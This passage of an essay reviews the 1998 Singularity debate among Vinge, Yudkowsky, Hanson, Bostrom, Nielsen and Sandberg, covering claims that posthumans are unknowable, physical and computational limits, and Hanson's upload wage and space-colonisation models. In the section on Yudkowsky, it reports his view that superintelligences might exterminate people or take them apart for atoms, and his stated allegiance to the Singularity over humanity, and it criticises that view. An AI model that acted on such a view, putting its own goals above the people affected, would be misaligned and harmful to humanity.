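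Yudkowsky thought people were wrong to picture the Singularity as their familiar world with some changes. People imagine something unfamiliar by changing one thing in their own world and working out the effects. Someone who imagines immortality, for instance, may keep marriage and careers and ask how a thousand extra years would affect each. This works only if everything else stays the same, and Yudkowsky expected the Singularity to change almost everything.

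He argued by tracing expectations back to their causes. People's default assumptions come from the norms they have observed. Those norms result from a vast network of causes, which ends in evolution, the physics of everyday objects, and game theory (the mathematics of how agents with goals of their own deal with one another). "None of these principles survive", he wrote, and he gave a reason in each case:

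- Evolution sometimes does better than an intelligent designer, but it would not do better than a superintelligent one, who would overrule whatever it had dictated.
- Everyday physics is wasteful. A basketball in flight contains septillions of particles that could be doing quantum computation, and together they trace one simple curve. A superintelligence could turn the same matter into an enormous computer and simulate the basketball with a tiny part of it.
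- Game theory needs several agents, and usually conflicting goals or limited resources. He asked whether any of these would remain.

In *Singularity Analysis*, a longer essay free of the symposium's word limit, Yudkowsky (1998) called this loss of foundations the "simplicity barrier". He distinguished it from a "complexity barrier", where a process is too complicated for a human brain to follow. A world behind the simplicity barrier might be quite simple, but people would still get it wrong because they would reason from causes that no longer operated.

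Yudkowsky supported the idea with his experience as a programmer. Programmers have complete control over their code, but they usually revise old programs because they lack the time and patience to start again. Yet when he came to understand a problem much better, he sometimes threw out hundreds of kilobytes of code or a whole program. A superintelligence would not get bored and could work quickly with few resources, so he saw no reason for it to alter existing things instead of rebuilding them. The new design would include an old feature only if the superintelligence would have invented it anyway.

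He thought the same would happen to people who became superintelligent themselves. People hope and fear partly because they don't know what will happen, and he asked whether either emotion could survive in a mind that instantly knew the probability of every statement. Reluctance to change one's own personality is also a fear, and without it a person would have no reason to leave the rest of their personality alone. Yudkowsky scorned people who expected their future selves to keep enjoying chocolate.

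He derived a test from this. Anyone who argues about life after the Singularity must be able to explain the argument to a "blank-slate AI", a machine that starts with no human assumptions.

### What the test rules out

The test is good at catching careless assumptions. A forecaster who says that posthumans will be jealous has to explain why a mind would feel jealousy if its ancestors never competed for mates. But when an argument fails the test, its conclusion may still be true for some other reason. Dolphins evolved a streamlined shape, and engineers give submarines a similar one, because water resists both. A designer who had never heard of dolphins could still arrive at that shape, so Yudkowsky's own exception for things that someone would have invented anyway leaves room for some forecasts.

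His case against the three foundations is also uneven. The basketball argument works for basketballs but does not extend to the laws of physics, which he relies on to say that a computer made from the same matter would work. He must also assume that a superintelligence would want more computing power, which is already a prediction about its goals. The commentary offers only questions against game theory. If several posthumans wanted the same scarce resource, game theory could apply to them as it does to people. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky allows that they might still compete, though by methods either too simple to need conscious attention or too complex to resemble human society.

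He claims there that even a minor change to one foundation would spread upwards and grow until it did as much damage as losing the foundation entirely. He gives no reason to expect this in general. Some systems amplify small changes, but others absorb large ones, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room at about the same temperature in January and April.

Yudkowsky also made claims about the aftermath. In his commentary he wrote that every intelligent race which avoids destroying itself goes through a Singularity, that the final stage can take a fraction of a second, and that human society will "evaporate". He said he would not have been surprised if the next day brought the last sunrise before something reshaped the Earth and Sun into computing elements. He called several such claims "facts", explaining that English has no word for an informed guess. Most of these claims concern what will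 disappear, which is easier to know than what will replace it, but the one about computing elements concerns the replacement.

Yudkowsky introduced *Singularity Analysis* as "a series of educated guesses about the nature of life after Vernor Vinge's Singularity", the question he had answered with "Mu". He listed sixteen "Zone Barriers", named after the zones in Vinge's novel, that might leave human life in place or keep superintelligences away from it, and he graded most of them for plausibility. He gave a moderate probability to superintelligences finding this universe inhospitable and leaving for another, and thought it less likely that they would keep people's earlier selves running in an archive. He rated it only "very slightly plausible" that they would keep arbitrary goals, such as ones human programmers had given them.

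He then reduced humanity's fate to three questions about superintelligences: whether they still need atoms for anything, whether they value humans, and, if so, whether they would force humans to become like them. If they need atoms and do not value humans, "we're dead". If they value humans but would not force them to change, people could live on in a simulated world until they chose to grow up. If they neither need atoms nor value humans, they would probably either leave people alone or give them all the computing capacity they wanted.

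Yudkowsky saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions and said he had no idea which were right. The questions are still useful for deciding what to investigate. He even thought he might bet that posthumans' behaviour, as humans saw it, would follow a few simple rules anyone could understand.

Yudkowsky's final wording in *Singularity Analysis* is much narrower than the 1996 slogan. He wrote that intelligence of this class will always be beyond human comprehension "in the internal processes if not necessarily the external goals", provided the intelligence is efficient or is dealing with issues that require such a mind. He considered the exceptions improbable, so he dropped them and repeated that the Singularity is beyond comprehension. His arguments come closer to supporting the version with the exceptions. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, he also asks whether a transhuman would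 need artificial danger to have fun, and gives an example of an activity he thinks would be fun.

### Why he wanted it sooner

Yudkowsky warned readers of his commentary that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity, and that he would side with the Singularity if he had to choose.

He reasoned that he could not work out the ultimate good himself, but that a more intelligent being would be better at working it out, more likely to be moved by it, and better equipped to bring it about. He concluded that he could best serve the ultimate good, whatever it was, by helping to create such a being. He said this was the one answer he could "elegantly program into an AI", so he believed it passed his own test.

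Yudkowsky argued that if the Singularity were evil, superintelligences would see that too and stop, or change their ways. If they exterminated people, he thought, their reasons would be so compelling that a victim who became a superintelligence would agree and "helpfully commit suicide". In 1996 he was sure that the Powers (the name for superhuman minds in *A Fire Upon the Deep*) would be ethical, and concluded that he would survive and become one. By September 1998, according to *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he was still sure they would be ethical but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He accepted that the only reward for his work might be a painful death for himself, those he loved and everyone else.

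He had a way of dealing with the possibility that nothing has any value. Let p be the probability that something does, and let V(a) be how good an action a would be in that case. If nothing has value, every action scores zero, so the expected value of a is

pV(a) + (1 − p) × 0 = pV(a)

and the action with the highest score is the same for every p above zero. Yudkowsky puts this in words, writing that the possibility of a meaningless universe "cancels out" when he decides where to put his effort.

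The cancellation does not hold if morality is arbitrary and depends on the observer, a possibility Yudkowsky himself raised in the commentary. Human extinction would then still be a loss to the people who wanted to live, so the second term would not be zero for them. Yudkowsky conceded that from this "selfish" perspective he could be "suicidally wrong", but added that immortality and godhood might be worth the risk.

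Moral truths might also exist without motivating every mind that knows them, since people often do things they know are wrong. Yudkowsky answered that true beliefs survive better than arbitrary ones when a mind keeps rewriting itself, because an arbitrary goal has to last through every revision and nothing restores it if it fades once. He gave an 85 per cent chance that rational goals would at some point become certain to win, at least in machines that humans could design. Bostrom, in the same symposium, expected a superintelligence to keep the values its makers gave it, and Yudkowsky later abandoned his own view.

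Yudkowsky's case for hastening the Singularity depends on a forecast that the minds after it will discover what is good and act on it. He could not have recommended the Singularity if nobody could say anything about its aftermath. He also treated the path to it as knowable. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies, resources and actions needed to reach it and proposed an institution to do the work.

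### "It is the Will of God"

Sandberg made the best-known complaint about this kind of talk, in a passage that Broderick quoted in his commentary. Sandberg called the Transcension, in which people turn into something unknowable, the most dangerous of his three versions because many discussions of it end with the statement that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards. He wrote that this stops inquiry, just as religious believers stop it by saying "It is the Will of God". He also thought it encouraged people to see the event as destiny and to feel helpless.

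The comparison works even if the unknowability claim is true. "It is the Will of God" fits a good harvest and a famine equally well, so it does not help a farmer decide what to plant. "We cannot predict anything" has the same defect as a reply to a particular forecast, because it does not show where that forecast goes wrong.

Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the Singularity, because this tended "to create a mental block". He added that anyone who really believed the Singularity was unpredictable would have no reason to try to make it go well. Hanson also wrote of a "mental block", saying that the word "unknowable" had kept many intelligent people from thinking seriously beyond a certain point. He wrote that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for trying, and he ended his commentary by asking Vinge to rebuke those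 fans.

Other commentators focused more on why the idea appealed to people. Max More called it "the ultimate technological orgasm" and said that it combined technological excitement with the essence of Christian hopes for an apocalypse. Peter McCluskey blamed the word "singularity". He thought its mathematical associations encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect a sudden vertical jump when they should expect an S-shaped curve, and he proposed calling the event "the transcendence" instead. Sullivan had seen nothing to suggest that belief in minds whose thoughts humans could never understand was more than "religious faith".

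Brin wrote that for most of the past, people had sought a higher state through prayer, morality or mental discipline. In the previous century, some had begun to look for it in knowledge and skill, a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism". He traced it through Marxism, Freudian psychology and eugenics, then the promise of nuclear energy too cheap to meter, the space colonies of the 1970s and 1980s, and the belief that encryption would make everyone free. He noticed that such hopes often come with contempt for existing society, which is "often unkind to bright philosophers, or nerds".

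Brin then said he believed a singularity was highly likely, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save civilisation. That is a good reason to hope for a singularity, but it does little to show that one is likely, and it resembles the thinking he had just warned against.

None of these comparisons shows that the forecast is false. People who want it to be true may still be right, though their desire gives them reason to check. Similarly, More said that the idea's appeal was why it deserved critical examination, and he went on to question its assumptions about speed.

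Yudkowsky invited the comparison with religion by calling the last stage the "Techno-Rapture" and the "Final Dawn". But he was also alert to wishful thinking, and in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* he wrote that a good philosophy contradicts its owner instead of conforming to his wishes. His own belief was not obviously comforting, since it allowed for the painful death of everyone he loved.

The charge against Yudkowsky is stronger on another point. In the same message, he said his dedication to the Singularity hardly changed as the probabilities of the various outcomes ranged from 0 to 90 per cent, and that this left him free to weigh the arguments calmly. But it also meant he had little need to weigh them. In *Singularity Analysis*, he admitted he had no idea what superintelligences would want, then added, "I don't need one", because he already had a rule for acting without it. If every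 answer to a question recommends the same course, people will probably stop working on the question, even if nobody tells them to.

### Vinge's replies

Vinge did not rebuke anyone, and told Hanson that he liked to speculate about what superhumans might be like despite his intuition about unknowability. He said it was fun and, if there was a soft takeoff (a passage to superhuman intelligence that takes years or decades), "a matter of life and death", presumably because people would then have time to act on what they had worked out. In a message to the list on 16 September, one of those from Finney and colleagues, he said he usually admitted that he had no business speculating before he did so.

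The reply's defense of speculation is strongest in a scenario that Vinge did not think the most likely. In that same message he ranked the possibilities as if betting on them and put a "very hard takeoff" first. But thinking ahead might also matter before a hard takeoff, since someone still has to design the machine that starts it.

Vinge noticed that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could make a machine with a human-level mind, while the symposium's commentators mostly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable. He had no "killer argument" against the commentators, but he thought the weak unknowability claim was "still very credible" and admitted that his intuition still favoured the strong one.

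Vinge included with his replies a short piece of speculation he had written for a British science fiction convention in 1996. He wrote that many people fear the posthuman era because they think of how humans treat animals, and he suggested bacteria and business corporations as better models. Very different types of bacteria pass genes to one another, so a strain that loses a competition may still contribute to later solutions. When a company fails, its staff and their knowledge usually go elsewhere. In his scenario, as in his 1993 essay, minds would merge and divide, this time as billions of nodes in a worldwide system. Competition would mostly be a kind of sharing, though the lack of a lasting self would still frighten people. He offered the scenario, with a smiley, as one "possible flavor of unknowability", but a critic could fairly call it a forecast.

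Vinge applied the charge of wishful thinking to himself. Replying to Brin, he said he suspected that he had entered the subject hoping logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". He added that any thinker who denies such a bias is at least deceiving himself. Yudkowsky's commentary moved him ("Yes, yes! I want to say"), and this made him more careful with it. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had called the Singularity both good and inevitable, and that many of the most successful ideologies have made both claims about themselves, whether or not they were true. A follower who believes both can feel virtuous and certain of winning, which is a strong reason to stop checking either claim. Vinge added that sometimes both are true, and proposed to watch events unfold and compare them with the scenarios people had imagined.

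### Whether discussion stopped

Hanson's complaint about rebukes had some basis. Yudkowsky had announced in 1996 that discussing life after the Singularity was futile. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled spending a lot of time telling people to worry about getting there instead of describing the utopia that would follow. He said he had been "particularly scathing" about certain failures of imagination.

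But rebukes did not always work. Sullivan's commentary began as a message to the list answering Yudkowsky's advocacy. It quotes the statement that the Powers are beyond human comprehension, followed by "Get the picture?" Sullivan replied "No. I don't" and argued the point for several paragraphs.

In the fifteen messages from the September debate, no one dismissed a forecast on the ground that nobody can know. Finney and others discussed what posthumans might do, how fast an economy with machine minds might grow, and whether a self could last through such changes. Hanson was the most open about setting topics aside, and he did so to keep the discussion focused. On 11 September he explained that he had not answered Bostrom's analysis of nanotechnology and uploads because Vinge had disavowed it, and that he supposed he should stop responding to Yudkowsky as well. Five days later Vinge wrote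 that he did not think he had written off Bostrom's upload scenario.

Yudkowsky had objected to the restriction on 11 September, the day Hanson explained it. In *Re: Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1998), he told Hanson that the Singularity was a real event that happens to civilisations, and that Vinge had noticed it but did not own it. Hanson could ask about Vinge's Singularity if he liked, Yudkowsky wrote, but "I'm asking about *Earth's* Singularity". He listed unknowability among its features but still wanted people to test his account against the facts.

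This evidence is limited because the fifteen messages are a selection, and whoever made it had little reason to include one-line dismissals. The debate was also organised, and its participants had come to argue. Hanson's more serious charge was that people had stopped thinking, and someone who decides a question is hopeless may never send a message about it.

Those who did write still disagreed at the end. On 20 September Mitchell Porter, another of the commentators, said he had discovered what would happen at the Singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. He reported that a superintelligence really would be incomprehensible to humans and would not raise them to its own level, but that whether it would leave them entirely alone "remains uncertain".

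## Predicting from physics, computation and economics

Several of the 1998 commentators answered the claim that the future was unknowable by naming constraints they thought would apply to any mind, however intelligent, such as the speed of light or competition for scarce resources. Broderick suspected that human history might offer no guidance after the middle of the twenty-first century, but he made an exception for "the austere rules of game-theory, and the remote laws of physics". Yudkowsky did not expect even game theory to survive.

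In his commentary, Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". Most predictions concern events less certain than tomorrow's sunrise, and he considered a future predictable to the extent that people can rationally judge some possibilities more probable than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to claim that people could make no useful predictions of this kind about a world with superhuman machines.

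One weakness of the definition is that equal probabilities depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. If posthumans either stay in the solar system or leave it, each option gets a probability of one half. Splitting the second option into leaving slowly and leaving quickly gives each of the three a third, so staying becomes less likely although nobody has learned anything. But this is at least as much of a problem for someone who believes in total unpredictability, who also has to say what total ignorance would look like.

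Nielsen accepted that predictions might become much less reliable. That is close to Vinge's weak unknowability claim, so he was disputing the strong one. He thought people could at least start to rule some futures out.

### Limits from physics and mathematics

Some people argued that technology would eventually make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so making predictions was pointless. Nielsen called this the "Defeatist Hypothesis". He replied that even if the premise were true, people have a poor understanding of what the laws allow, and ordinary research can improve that understanding.

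Nielsen's first example was Einstein's special theory of relativity, under which observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events came first. For some observers, a signal faster than light would therefore arrive before it was sent, and with a suitable relay a reply could reach the sender before the question went out. Nobody has seen anything like this, and there are other reasons to reject it, so he thought faster-than-light communication was very probably impossible for machines as well as people.

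His second example was the no-cloning theorem, which two groups of researchers found in 1982. It states that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a device copies the state |0⟩ as |00⟩ and the state |1⟩ as |11⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so if the input is a weighted combination of the two states, the output must be the same combination of the two results:

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ → a|00⟩ + b|11⟩

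Two true copies of the input would instead be

a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

The middle terms vanish only if a or b is zero, so the device fails whenever both are nonzero. Physicists had known everything they needed for this proof since the 1920s. The example shows that people can discover a limit on all future technology without new physics and without knowing what the technology will be.

Vinge recalled saying, or having a character say, that after the Singularity any goal would be attainable if a human could state it and measure success objectively. Nielsen's argument moved him a little from this view, and he granted that Nielsen had given good examples of clear but unattainable goals.

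Yudkowsky (1999) was less impressed. In *TECH*, a message to the list, he wrote that a news article had made him think, "So much for the black-hole limits on Jupiter Brains". He imagined folding planet-sized computers into pockets of space that were larger inside than outside, though he admitted he didn't know whether physics would allow it. He also asked, with some relish, who had been talking about fundamental limits in the discussion a year earlier. His point was reasonable, because a limit derived from the physics of 1998 could fail if that physics turned out to be wrong. But relativity had by then survived more than ninety years of tests, so a forecaster could still consider a future without faster-than-light messages much more likely than one with them.

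Limits from mathematics look safer, because no experiment can overturn a proof. Nielsen's main example was a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. The task is to find the output, 0 or 1, of a circuit, which is a network of simple logic gates. Given the whole circuit, a computer can easily work through it gate by gate. In the succinct version, the computer receives only a short description from which it could reconstruct the circuit. A description with a few hundred symbols can specify 2³⁰⁰ gates, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so working through them one at a time is hopeless.

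Nielsen wrote that computer scientists had proved that neither classical nor quantum computers can solve this problem, Succinct Circuit Value, efficiently. He was right about ordinary deterministic computers. "Efficiently" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of problems these computers can solve in polynomial time, and EXP is the class they can solve in exponential time. Theorists have proved that some problems in EXP are outside P, and that Succinct Circuit Value is as hard as any problem in EXP. An efficient method for it would therefore solve every problem in EXP efficiently, which is impossible because some of them are outside P.

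The claim about quantum computers goes further than the proof. The problems that they can solve efficiently form a class called BQP, and theorists know that

P ⊆ BQP ⊆ EXP

Since P and EXP differ, BQP must differ from at least one of them, but nobody has proved that it differs from EXP, as Nielsen's claim requires. Very few experts expect a quantum computer to solve Succinct Circuit Value efficiently, so his claim is a good forecast, though unproven.

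Nielsen added that even modest instances of the problem are impossible in practice. The proof doesn't establish this, because it concerns the worst cases as the input grows. For example, if the last gate of a gigantic circuit outputs 1 whatever the other gates do, a clever machine might detect this and solve that instance.

A better example, which he mentioned only in passing, is that no algorithm can classify all topological spaces. For shapes of four or more dimensions, no algorithm can always decide whether two descriptions are of the same shape, apart from stretching and bending. A quantum computer doesn't help, because a classical computer can simulate it given enough time, and the proof holds however much time is allowed.

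In July 1998, Nielsen had also suggested on the list that a quantum computer might be "incomprehensible" in the sense that no classical computer that fits in the universe could simulate it. Hanson asked whether this was the relevant sense, and Nielsen agreed that it was not. People can't reproduce every step of a large quantum computation, but they can know what problem it solves and check some of the answers. For example, if a machine factors a large number, anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors.

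### A mind as wide as Jupiter

A limit on signals also constrains minds. The extropians called a planet-sized computer a "Jupiter brain", and Sandberg (1999) worked out how physics would constrain one in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*.

Jupiter is about 143,000 kilometres wide and light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs about 0.48 seconds to cross a computer of that width. Sandberg's later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the average delay between two random points in a sphere of radius R as 36R/35c, where c is the speed of light. For Jupiter, that is about a quarter of a second.

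Whether a quarter of a second is long depends on how fast the parts work. Sandberg measured this with the ratio

S = L/(vt)

where L is the length of the system, v is the speed of its signals and t is the time that one part needs for a basic step. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at about 100 metres a second and its cells need about a thousandth of a second, so S is about 1. If the parts of a Jupiter-sized computer switch in a trillionth of a second, S is nearly 500 billion. Each part could take hundreds of billions of steps while it waited for an answer from the far side.

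Sandberg noted that the human mind acts as a whole over some hundreds of milliseconds, and concluded that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could extend 30,000 kilometres before signal delays began to slow it down. By the same reasoning, a mind as wide as Jupiter could run at only about a fifth of human speed when acting as a whole. The prisoner in Vinge's 1993 essay, who thinks a million times faster than his jailers, would have to fit his mind into about 30 metres.

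A Jupiter brain could still be intelligent despite these delays. Human beings already react faster than their whole brain can deliberate, because local systems handle most perception and movement while the slower, higher levels only supervise. Sandberg thought a much larger mind could add more such levels and still experience itself as a unity. The speed of light therefore leaves a choice between a small mind that thinks quickly as a whole and a large one whose parts do most of the thinking.

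Other limits narrow the design further. A solid diamond sphere with a radius above about 9,760 kilometres, roughly a seventh of Jupiter's, would collapse under its own weight. Sandberg's own example, Zeus, has a radius of 9,000 kilometres, and its processors form a layer a little over a kilometre thick around an interior full of connections. Erasing a bit of information also takes energy, at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This minimum is about a hundredth as large at 3 degrees above absolute zero as at room temperature, so Zeus runs cold. A later paper, *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, uses thermodynamics to estimate the most information that any civilisation could process.

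Sandberg wrote that the exact uses of these machines "cannot be predicted", because those uses would depend on the needs and desires of the machines' builders.

### Wages when workers can copy themselves

Economics, unlike physics, might predict how people or posthumans will behave, even if minds can copy themselves. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumed they could and worked out the consequences with otherwise ordinary economics. Vinge, Finney and More commented on drafts.

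Hanson supposes that scientists learn how small units of the brain work, such as cells or synapses, without learning how the whole brain thinks. They record every unit and connection in one person's brain and run the model on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough, the upload behaves as the person did. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new type of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. (The no-cloning theorem would prevent it only if a mind depended on delicate quantum states, and Hanson thought Penrose's suggestion along those lines "extremely unlikely".)

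His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school. She doesn't have to be rich, because a lender can buy the copy's computer and take repayment from its wages. The offer stays attractive as long as wages exceed the lowest amount she would accept for a copy, so the copies multiply and their competition pushes wages down.

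Hanson later gave Gizmodo a formula for where the wage in each type of job would settle. In symbols it is

w = h + T/n + m

where h is the cost of renting and running the computer, T is the cost of training one upload for the job, n is the number of copies that share this training, and m is whatever extra it takes to make two productive uploads compete for the work.

Suppose human lawyers earn $100,000 a year. A computer costs $10,000 a year, training costs $50,000 for each year of a career, and m is $1,000. A single upload then has to earn $61,000 a year, which is less than a human lawyer earns. With a thousand copies, training costs $50 per copy, and the wage can fall to $11,050. Until the wage falls that far, every new copy earns its lender a profit. If the price of computers then halves, the wage falls again to $6,050.

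The argument depends on four main assumptions:

- uploads become affordable while human labour is still valuable, before anyone can design a human-level mind from scratch;
- copying is cheap, and a copy is ready to work at once;
- at least a few skilled uploads accept large numbers of copies at low pay, and do not conspire to keep wages up;
- the law allows the copying and lets lenders collect their debts.

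Hanson's third assumption requires only a few people willing to live near subsistence, though it sounds the least plausible because few would agree to that today. Those who accept will have many more copies than those who refuse, so the typical upload would soon have the values of the handful who were most willing. Hanson expects the survivors to give up "frills" that don't raise their long-term productivity. He doesn't expect them to become as poor as possible, since an upload that copied itself without regard to cost would eventually lose out to one that invested well. He also expects the survivors to care less about dying. A copy made for one risky job might regard its end as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much.

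The fourth assumption is more fragile. Hanson expected strong political opposition to "machine-people" with strange values, but argued that without a world government some country would go ahead. His argument, like Vinge's that nobody could prevent the Singularity, fails if governments can enforce an agreement.

Hanson argued that falling wages need not make everyone poorer. Total wealth would rise, so people who owned shares in the businesses that financed uploads could stop working and still get richer. In the example, a human lawyer loses about $89,000 a year in wages. She is better off if her investment income rises by more than that, but worse off if all she owns is her training. Hanson advised his readers to diversify. *Racing Toward The Spike* also quotes him as saying that uploads who limited their copying could turn a small nest egg into "fabulous wealth", even though the typical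 copy would live near subsistence.

Hanson also used physics to predict how uploads might live. A mind that runs 260 times faster than normal would find a full-sized body unbearably slow, but a shorter body can move its limbs faster. He calculated that a body about 7 millimetres tall could keep up with such a mind while using 16 watts, and said it would glow in air.

In October 1997 a subscriber to the list worked out a similar upload economy, apparently without knowing about Hanson's argument on wages. Sandberg told him that Hanson's essay seemed to reach the same conclusion, and the subscriber replied, "And here's me thinking I'm original." This is modest evidence that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true.

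Hanson (2000) put a version of the argument to the list again, stating its premise and conclusion separately. He added that the first uploads would mostly be corporate projects, with a head start in filling the available jobs. He told his critics to question the premise, question the inference or accept the conclusion. Robert Bradbury questioned the premise. He thought computers would take a long time to become cheap enough, and that by then uploads would have to compete with humans who had improved themselves. Finney worried about the uploads' quality of life.

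Hanson partly answers Finney in his essay. He says that highly copied uploads prefer many poor copies to one rich one, just as parents accept the expense of children. But the original upload makes that choice, and most of the hardship falls on the copies. Hanson also expected lenders to look for people with "extreme and pliable values", and he warned that pirates might steal a copy and torture millions of duplicates into working as slaves, so the outcome could be terrible even if his forecast were correct.

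As an answer to Vinge, the essay has a limit that Hanson states himself. His uploads are human minds, so they are weakly superhuman at most. He ends his forecast at the point where people can design human-level minds cheaply or substantially modify existing ones, for instance by merging copies, and says that it seems "particularly hard to project beyond this point". The minds that Vinge thought would be strangest come after that point. The reasoning about wages may still apply to them, since it depends on how cheaply new workers can be produced, not on whether they are human. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* uses a growth model to extend this reasoning to machines in general. In the model, wages first rise as computers make people more productive, and can fall once computers do most of the jobs.

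### Colonists and missing aliens

Selection also lets Hanson predict how colonists would behave without knowing what they want. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) assumed that colonists vary, that each colony decides for itself, and that whoever reaches an empty star first can keep it. Astronomers who searched for extraterrestrial life had mostly guessed at its character. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for example, thought that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves and leave only peaceful ones, which would expand slowly.

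In his model, a colony grows at an "oasis" such as a star, then launches "seeds" towards other oases. Many seeds die on the way. If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives on average, it has G = N/A successors. If the surviving seeds land at a distance x after a time T, the lineage advances at a speed of x/T.

Suppose that seeds fly 10 light-years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years, and that one in 500 survives. In one lineage, each colony grows for 30 years and then launches 1,000 seeds, so it has two successors and the lineage advances 10 light-years every 50 years. In another, each colony launches after 20 years, when it has the resources for only 500 seeds, so it has one successor but the lineage advances 10 light-years every 40 years. After a thousand years, the first lineage has travelled 200 light-years and the second 250.

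Whenever G is greater than 1 at the frontier, some lineage can give up growth for speed and pull ahead. This continues until G equals 1, when on average one seed from each colony survives to found another. From then on, the colonists at the front travel at the highest speed they can sustain and devote all the resources they can to moving, whatever their ancestors valued. The paper's title refers to this waste of resources that nobody owns.

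Hanson announced the paper on the list on 17 March 1998, and subscribers soon attacked its assumptions. Wei Dai suggested that colonists in the same area could enforce property rights. Hanson replied that the resources needed to catch anyone who slipped ahead would rise exponentially with their lead. Wei Dai also thought the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions and leave the interiors nearly untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay that way for long, but said someone would need to build a model to find out. A year later, in a message titled *Burning Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1999) reported that the journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit the paper.

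Selection also needs many generations. The later paper *Space races* considers settlers who travel very long distances in each jump, so that there are few generations and competition might favour other strategies. The speed of light limits how much a civilisation gains by spreading faster. A civilisation that spreads at 99 per cent of light speed fills about 97 per cent of the volume it would fill in the same time at 99.9 per cent. If two civilisations start far apart, the one that uses fewer resources to spread may lose very little.

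Bostrom's simpler prediction is that a superintelligence would spread into space in a spherical wave of colonisation. Physics limits how fast the wave could travel but doesn't explain why the superintelligence would expand. The usual explanation is that more matter and energy help with almost any goal, though a superintelligence that wanted only to be left alone might not expand.

Bostrom therefore disagreed with Vinge about Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why people see no aliens if the universe has had so much time to produce them. Vinge had suggested that civilisations pass through their own Singularities and become too weird for people to interact with. Bostrom argued that a wave of colonists that took apart planets or surrounded stars would be visible even to people who couldn't understand the colonists. The weirdness would also have to stop every civilisation from expanding, because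 a single one that expanded could fill the galaxy. Hanson argues in *The Great Filter* that we should expect someone to colonise unused resources eventually, so we need to explain why they remain untouched.

Replying to Brin, who had listed self-destruction among humanity's possible futures, Vinge partly conceded the point, writing that intelligence as a "self-lethal adaptation" would explain the Fermi paradox better than the Singularity would. This removes one piece of support for the idea that posthumans would be unknowable, but it isn't evidence against that idea, because perhaps no civilisation close enough for us to see has produced posthumans.

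Hanson's colonisation paper raises another possibility, that the wave has already passed. Colonists who must hurry to stay at the front would leave few people behind, and any stragglers would be too busy catching up to build large structures or send messages. The region behind the front should then look roughly like ours, with a lone inhabited planet and large amounts of unused material. One subscriber to the list objected that "squatters" would follow the pioneers and stay. Hanson found this plausible but said he had not modelled it. His paper also predicts a visible wall of colonisation at some distance from Earth, and perhaps some abandoned rubbish, so astronomers could in principle test the idea.

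The apparently empty sky fits Bostrom's wave if civilisations are rare, Hanson's if they are hasty, and Vinge's view if they are strange or extinct. Choosing between them on this evidence requires an independent estimate of how often civilisations arise.

### What the constraints leave open

Nielsen conceded that the constraints he had described were "arguably not so interesting". He was unsure whether people could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, because such forecasts are difficult even for existing societies. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so no government on Earth could manage a colony there from day to day. But that delay does not determine whether the colony would be a democracy, a dictatorship or a single mind.

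He also thought people should not assume that superintelligent machines would rule. The physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and very intelligent machines might not want or be able to control every part of people's lives. Humans and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth because they mostly do not compete for the same things. If machines left some areas of life to people, those areas might remain as predictable as they are now. Vinge liked the comparison and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data rates could be higher. He added that second-rate superhumans might still be stuck in human territory.

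Economics can predict a good deal about a future in which several agents compete, but the predictions assume this competition and don't show that it will occur. Bostrom thought economic rationality would make some of the behaviour of competing posthumans predictable, but he suspected that there might not be independent competitors. A single dominant agent could pay its copies whatever it liked and restrain expansion at the frontier. Hanson came to put more weight on this possibility, and wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the mix of personalities among future colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

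Hanson carried the method furthest in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. "Em" is short for "emulation", his later word for an upload. He kept the premise of the 1994 essay and used standard results from economics and other fields to describe the resulting society in much more detail, including its work, cities and family life. Every added detail depends on the premise and usually on further assumptions, so the whole picture is less likely to be right than the simple prediction about wages.

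In 2023, Steve Bowers returned to the objections of 2000 on the forum of Orion's Arm, a shared science-fiction setting. He wrote that human emulations were unlikely to be the earliest sentient artificial intelligences, and that it would be cruel to use them as "data slaves", confined in a virtual environment with innumerable copies of themselves. Finney had made the second objection in milder words. Only the first counts against the forecast, and it has grown stronger, because by 2026 researchers had made great progress with artificial intelligence that they did not copy from any individual brain, while nobody had uploaded a human being. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, Hanson had allowed for artificial intelligence arriving before uploads, and he told readers to prepare for it in the same way, by owning something other than their ability to work.

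## Predicting from the values of the makers

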